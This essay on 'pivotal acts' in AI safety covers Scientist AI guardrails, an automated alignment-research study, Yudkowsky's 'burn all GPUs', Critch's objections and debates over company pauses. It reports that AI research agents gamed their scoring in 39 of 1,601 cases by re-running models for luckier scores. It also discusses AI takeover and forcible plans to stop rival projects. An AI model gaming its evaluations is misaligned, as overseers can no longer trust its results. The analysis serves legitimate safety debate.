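Bengio and his colleagues name three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up science, acting as a guardrail on AI agents, and helping people work out how to build smarter AI safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the chance is too high.

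An advocate of the test would say that faster science is another contribution to the common pool. The guardrail is more relevant to the danger, but it only protects against agents whose owners install it, and the careless rival may not. If governments made guardrails compulsory everywhere, stopping the rival would depend mostly on the law and its enforcement, although a good guardrail might make such a law easier to pass.

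Helping to design safe superintelligence comes closest to passing, because a reliable answer could change everybody's prospects. It is also the kind of help that worried Bob most. Bengio would answer that a system without goals has no reason to include a trick in its answer. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can train a very capable system to understand the world without also giving it goals. The test can't settle that question, but it does show that design help depends on the answer more than the other two uses do.

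### Automated alignment researchers

In a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to do alignment research. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and helping with harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model to misbehave less.

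The agents worked in a loop for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a benchmark, for example, closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

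For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

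The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by re-running the same model to get a better score by chance, though none of these became a reported method.

The methods may carry an alignment tax as well. The best ones lowered the models' instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

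Chen and colleagues claim that automating research on well-understood alignment failures may soon be practical. They chose such failures partly because research on them is comparatively safe to automate. A benchmark measures whether a fix works, so an agent can't succeed just by persuading a human judge. An advocate of the test would point out that this safety comes from confining the agents to problems that people already know how to measure, and that the failures that matter most in a more powerful AI may not be among them. The researchers themselves warn that the agents have nothing to aim at where no benchmark exists.

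The common-pool objection is harder to apply here. If AI agents make alignment research cheap enough, the pool could grow a great deal. Arbital's uploaded researchers pass the test because they gain so much time relative to everyone else. But AI companies can also use the same AI agents to make AI more capable, where results are often easier to measure, so alignment research may not gain on capabilities research.

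A defender could reply that the agents only have to make the next, slightly better AI safe, and that AI can then do the same for its successor. Carlsmith (2025) describes such a plan in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doubts that today's methods will work on a true superintelligence, but hopes they will keep AI trustworthy until it can solve alignment itself. He points to the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that AI can solve theoretical problems that defeated people for decades. That plan names a decisive use, so it answers the challenge in "Safe but useless" if every step works.

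Chen and colleagues tried one such step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging, but Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet (158 against 156 on one index), and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

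## Must a useful AI perform one decisive act?

The test requires a pivotal act, so its results depend on what counts as one. The formal definition is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. On Arbital, "pivotal act" is a guarded term, meaning that the site's contributors expect people to stretch it and ask them not to. They were thinking of people like the applicant with the robotic cars.

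"Pivotal act" originally meant any event that drastically changed the outcome, including an AI taking over the universe. On 16 November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, added the word "positive" to limit the term to good events. The editor thought destroying the world was much easier than saving it, so under the old definition the question "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" had two very different answers. Arbital now calls the bad events existential catastrophes.

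People still use "pivotal act" in different ways. Many use it to mean shutting down every rival AI project, although Arbital's example of fifty uploaded researchers doesn't involve shutting down any. Others stretch it to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years, which helps only if somebody has a plan for using those years.

### Burning all the GPUs

In point 6 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that while only a few groups have AGI, they must use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which tiny machines destroy the world's AI chips.

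Yudkowsky doesn't propose actually shutting down all the GPUs in the world, because the machines doing it would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to gauge how much power a real pivotal act would need, and calls it a mild overestimate. Anyone can then ask whether an alignment method would work on an AI that powerful. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, because the AI is either too weak for the job or too hard to align.

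Yudkowsky also chose the example because he can disown it. He says all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss. His caution is understandable, but it prevents readers from examining the acts he has in mind.

Burning the GPUs might not be enough. In a LessWrong discussion, *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a critic argued that every government would then treat the AI team as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and it would probably have to govern the world afterwards. A defender agreed that melting the chips isn't pivotal unless something stops people from making more, and suggested nanomachines that keep destroying GPUs for years. The critic expected people to find a way around the machines' definition of a GPU.

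If the critic is right, Yudkowsky underestimates how capable a useful AI must be, and even fewer AI designs could pass his test. The critic concluded that convincing governments might be no harder than performing one decisive act.

### Is there a weak pivotal act?

In point 7 Yudkowsky says that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He argues that if a weak act were enough, people could do it now without AI. They can't, in his view, because they face opponents who are about as capable as they are and don't want the problem solved. They therefore need a system that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and its safety can't come from being weak.

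The last step doesn't follow, because an AI can be better than people at one thing and weak at everything else. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts protein shapes far better than people could, and nobody expects it to take over the world. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that every ability sufficient to stop all the rivals is dangerous.

That is very plausible for acts of force, since an AI that could overpower every other AI project could presumably overpower everyone else. It is less clear for acts that work by agreement. If a fairly harmless AI helped engineers design a cheap, reliable way to check that no country was training a forbidden system, governments might sign a treaty that they would reject today.

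Yudkowsky would probably group this with the proposals that he thinks won't stop a careless rival. His example is letting GPT-4 improve public debate on Twitter, which he says would be "cool" but wouldn't prevent the disaster. In rejecting such proposals, he relies on a judgement about politics that his argument about the power of AI systems does little to support.

In point 11 he also says that weak pivotal acts aren't known, "and not for want of people looking for them". The failed search is some evidence that none exist, but the searchers were a small community and mostly looked for things that one AI project could do by itself. They could easily have missed something that takes many institutions.

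### Critch's objection to planning one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI leaves the other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group must therefore attack the others. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help to regulate AI.

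Critch mainly argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to hack, sabotage or threaten its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and as it grows its staff will start to distrust each other. Employees leave and talk, so rivals learn that the company is willing to destroy their hardware. They become frightened and race harder. If the company gets the power it wanted, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it.

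He would like humanity to have a way of disabling computers in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he wants someone other than AGI developers to build them.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to start with a much simpler task: getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Yudkowsky said he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch then managed the harder task.

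The challenge is a good one, but the lack of a gain-of-function ban is weak evidence that a ban was impossible, because few people have pushed for one. One participant in the *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* discussion vaguely remembered that the leading biosecurity people hadn't focused on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress.

In the same discussion, a commenter called John complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting governments to act together. Critch answered that John was ignoring the harm done by the intention to act alone. John said he had taken that harm into account, and that aiming to act alone still raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude".

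John's request for a comparison is fair, but his estimate is extremely confident. A difference of two orders of magnitude means that the joint effort could have at most a 1% chance of success, even if a company acting alone were certain to succeed.

Critch described his alternative more fully in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022). He imagines an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each built a part. Critch quotes Yudkowsky's point about weak acts with approval but draws the opposite lesson, that nobody should encourage one actor to try to change the world alone, because it can't do so safely.

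Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's plan sounded gentler only because it was vague. He is right that it was vague. But Critch was worried about how rivals react to one company's secret plan, and they might react differently to a system they had helped negotiate.

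### Ten small efforts

Another critic on LessWrong wanted people to stop using the term altogether, arguing that it splits a continuous range of actions into two artificial classes and encourages people to think up heroic plans. Engineers make nuclear power stations safe mostly by adding many layers of defence and stopping failures from spreading. Armed men could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but power stations don't rely on single big interventions like that for most of their safety.

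A defender of the term answered that these are general rules about complex systems, and that anyone who relies on them too much will die in the one case where they fail. AGI is new, the defender argued, so the absence of pivotal acts in history proves little. The defender also thought that vague plans feel more hopeful because nobody has to face their difficulties.

Each side is partly right, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year, and each of ten efforts removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce it to 10% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5% a year.

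| Efforts | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| One | 9% | 39% | 0.9% |
| Ten | 3.5% | 70% | 17% |

Together, the ten efforts double the chance of getting through the decade, but none comes close to being pivotal, so a funder who applied Arbital's standard to each one separately would reject them all. A risk of 3.5% a year is still fatal in the long run, so somebody has to use the extra time to end the danger. The example also assumes that the underlying risk stays constant, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to rise as more groups become able to build AGI.

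Christiano raised a similar objection in 2022, in a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act was misguided, and that looking for one led to unrealistic pictures of what AI companies should do. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. If aligned systems already do most of the profitable work, for instance, a new hostile system has less to gain.

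That last suggestion challenges the deck-of-cards analogy, because it means the ordinary cards can change what happens when somebody draws a black ace. The suggestion depends on AI improving gradually enough for the aligned systems to spread first, which Yudkowsky doubts.

### After the rivals have stopped

A pivotal act might also gain less time than its supporters expect. One LessWrong post argues that a project could shut down all its competitors and still have to hurry because of "internal time pressure" from its own situation.

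The post illustrates this with an AI that the UN Security Council has authorised. It stops every other project permanently, but people must quickly choose the goals of a more powerful successor. Only one of the many proposals has a flaw, and nobody notices it. If that proposal wins, people live long and pleasant lives, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. The author wants researchers to start studying such choices now because they may not have time later.

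The scenario is contrived, and the post gives little reason to think this kind of pressure is likely, but it does show that stopping the rivals and gaining time are separate achievements. One commenter objected that an act that doesn't gain ample time isn't a pivotal act. Another pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic increase in the chance of success.

### If nobody else may build it

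All these arguments still rest on the assumption that somebody else will build dangerous AI unless an AI-assisted act stops them. An enforced international halt would make that assumption false, and people could then judge a weak, safe AI like any other product, by whether it does some good.

MIRI has come to favour this way out. Yudkowsky had written in *AGI Ruin* that people can't just decide not to build AGI. In 2023 he called for governments to stop large training runs everywhere, track every GPU sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike even at some risk of nuclear war. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its 2025 statement *The Problem* argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Nate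 Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case that year in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This is only a partial reversal, since Yudkowsky had already made an exception for a worldwide halt. But his position is now surprisingly close to Critch's. Both want states to do the stopping, and neither wants an AI company to do it by force. The questions about monitoring and violence that Yudkowsky put to Critch in 2022 apply equally to MIRI's halt, and Yudkowsky answered them bluntly in his 2023 proposal.

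The halt also weakens point 7, where Yudkowsky argued that people can't solve the problem now and must rely on an AI that can do what they can't. If a treaty is possible, people can solve at least the urgent part of the problem themselves, and a modest AI that made the treaty easier to verify could matter a great deal. If a treaty isn't possible, the old argument stands, and MIRI is working on something it once had good reasons to think hopeless.

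### Can one company usefully stop alone?

The same assumption was central to a dispute in November 2026 about what a single AI company should do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had published the essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about AI must stop building it whatever their rivals do, and that their worried employees should resign.

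Alexander is open to a pause, and in *Open Thread 427* he complains that opponents keep "falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral". According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably fail, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C. In that plan, the more careful companies get as far ahead as possible, pause together when AI is about to become very dangerous, and use their lead to work on safety. They release their AI just before the careless companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they lose the lead the plan depends on.

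This is the "safe but useless" objection applied to a company instead of an AI. A company that has stopped is harmless, like Yudkowsky's sponge, but it does nothing about the rival six months behind. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, agrees with Alexander. He argues that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up, and no company would have enough of a lead to take precautions that would slow it down.

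Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts to "we are the good guys", so we should build powerful AI before the bad guys do. He reminds Alexander of an older essay in which Alexander praised weapons that work better for good people than for bad ones, such as honest argument. Racing isn't one of them, because every company can tell itself that it is one of the good guys. Critch had earlier made much the same complaint about pivotal acts.

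Alexander replied with analogies, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answered with the analogy of a group of citizens who plan to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and who promise to restore democracy afterwards. A government that foiled the cartels' plot would still have to decide whether to arrest the citizens.

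Pace's analogy seems to fit better. A careful company could kill everyone by succeeding at what it set out to build, whereas Ukraine's army doesn't risk destroying Ukraine's allies by winning. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if the careful company is much more likely than its rivals to build a safe system, as well as more likely to mean well.

A pivotal act also requires a long enough lead over competitors. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's behaviour as a version of Plan C that ends in a gamble on a pivotal act, and expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it needs to pause. A month is very little time to solve alignment. A short lead also weakens the case for stopping instead. If the second company is a month behind, the leader's decision to stop delays the most advanced AI by about a month, unless it changes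 what the others do.

Mowshowitz thinks it may well do so. He argues that resignations with public warnings help raise the alarm, and that every advance by a leading company uses up time. He concedes that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but tentatively expects reasonable ones to help both plans.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause in its own terms and resumes training if the others don't follow.

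Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for what happens if the race continues, so his objections don't apply to this proposal. Companies could instead promise to stop if others do. Irving argues that such promises may not be easier to get, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

Such a pause would directly test the assumption about rivals. If they carried on, the company would lose some months and perhaps its whole lead. If they stopped too, it would achieve something Yudkowsky thought would require an AI able to burn all the GPUs, at least for as long as everyone kept to the pause.
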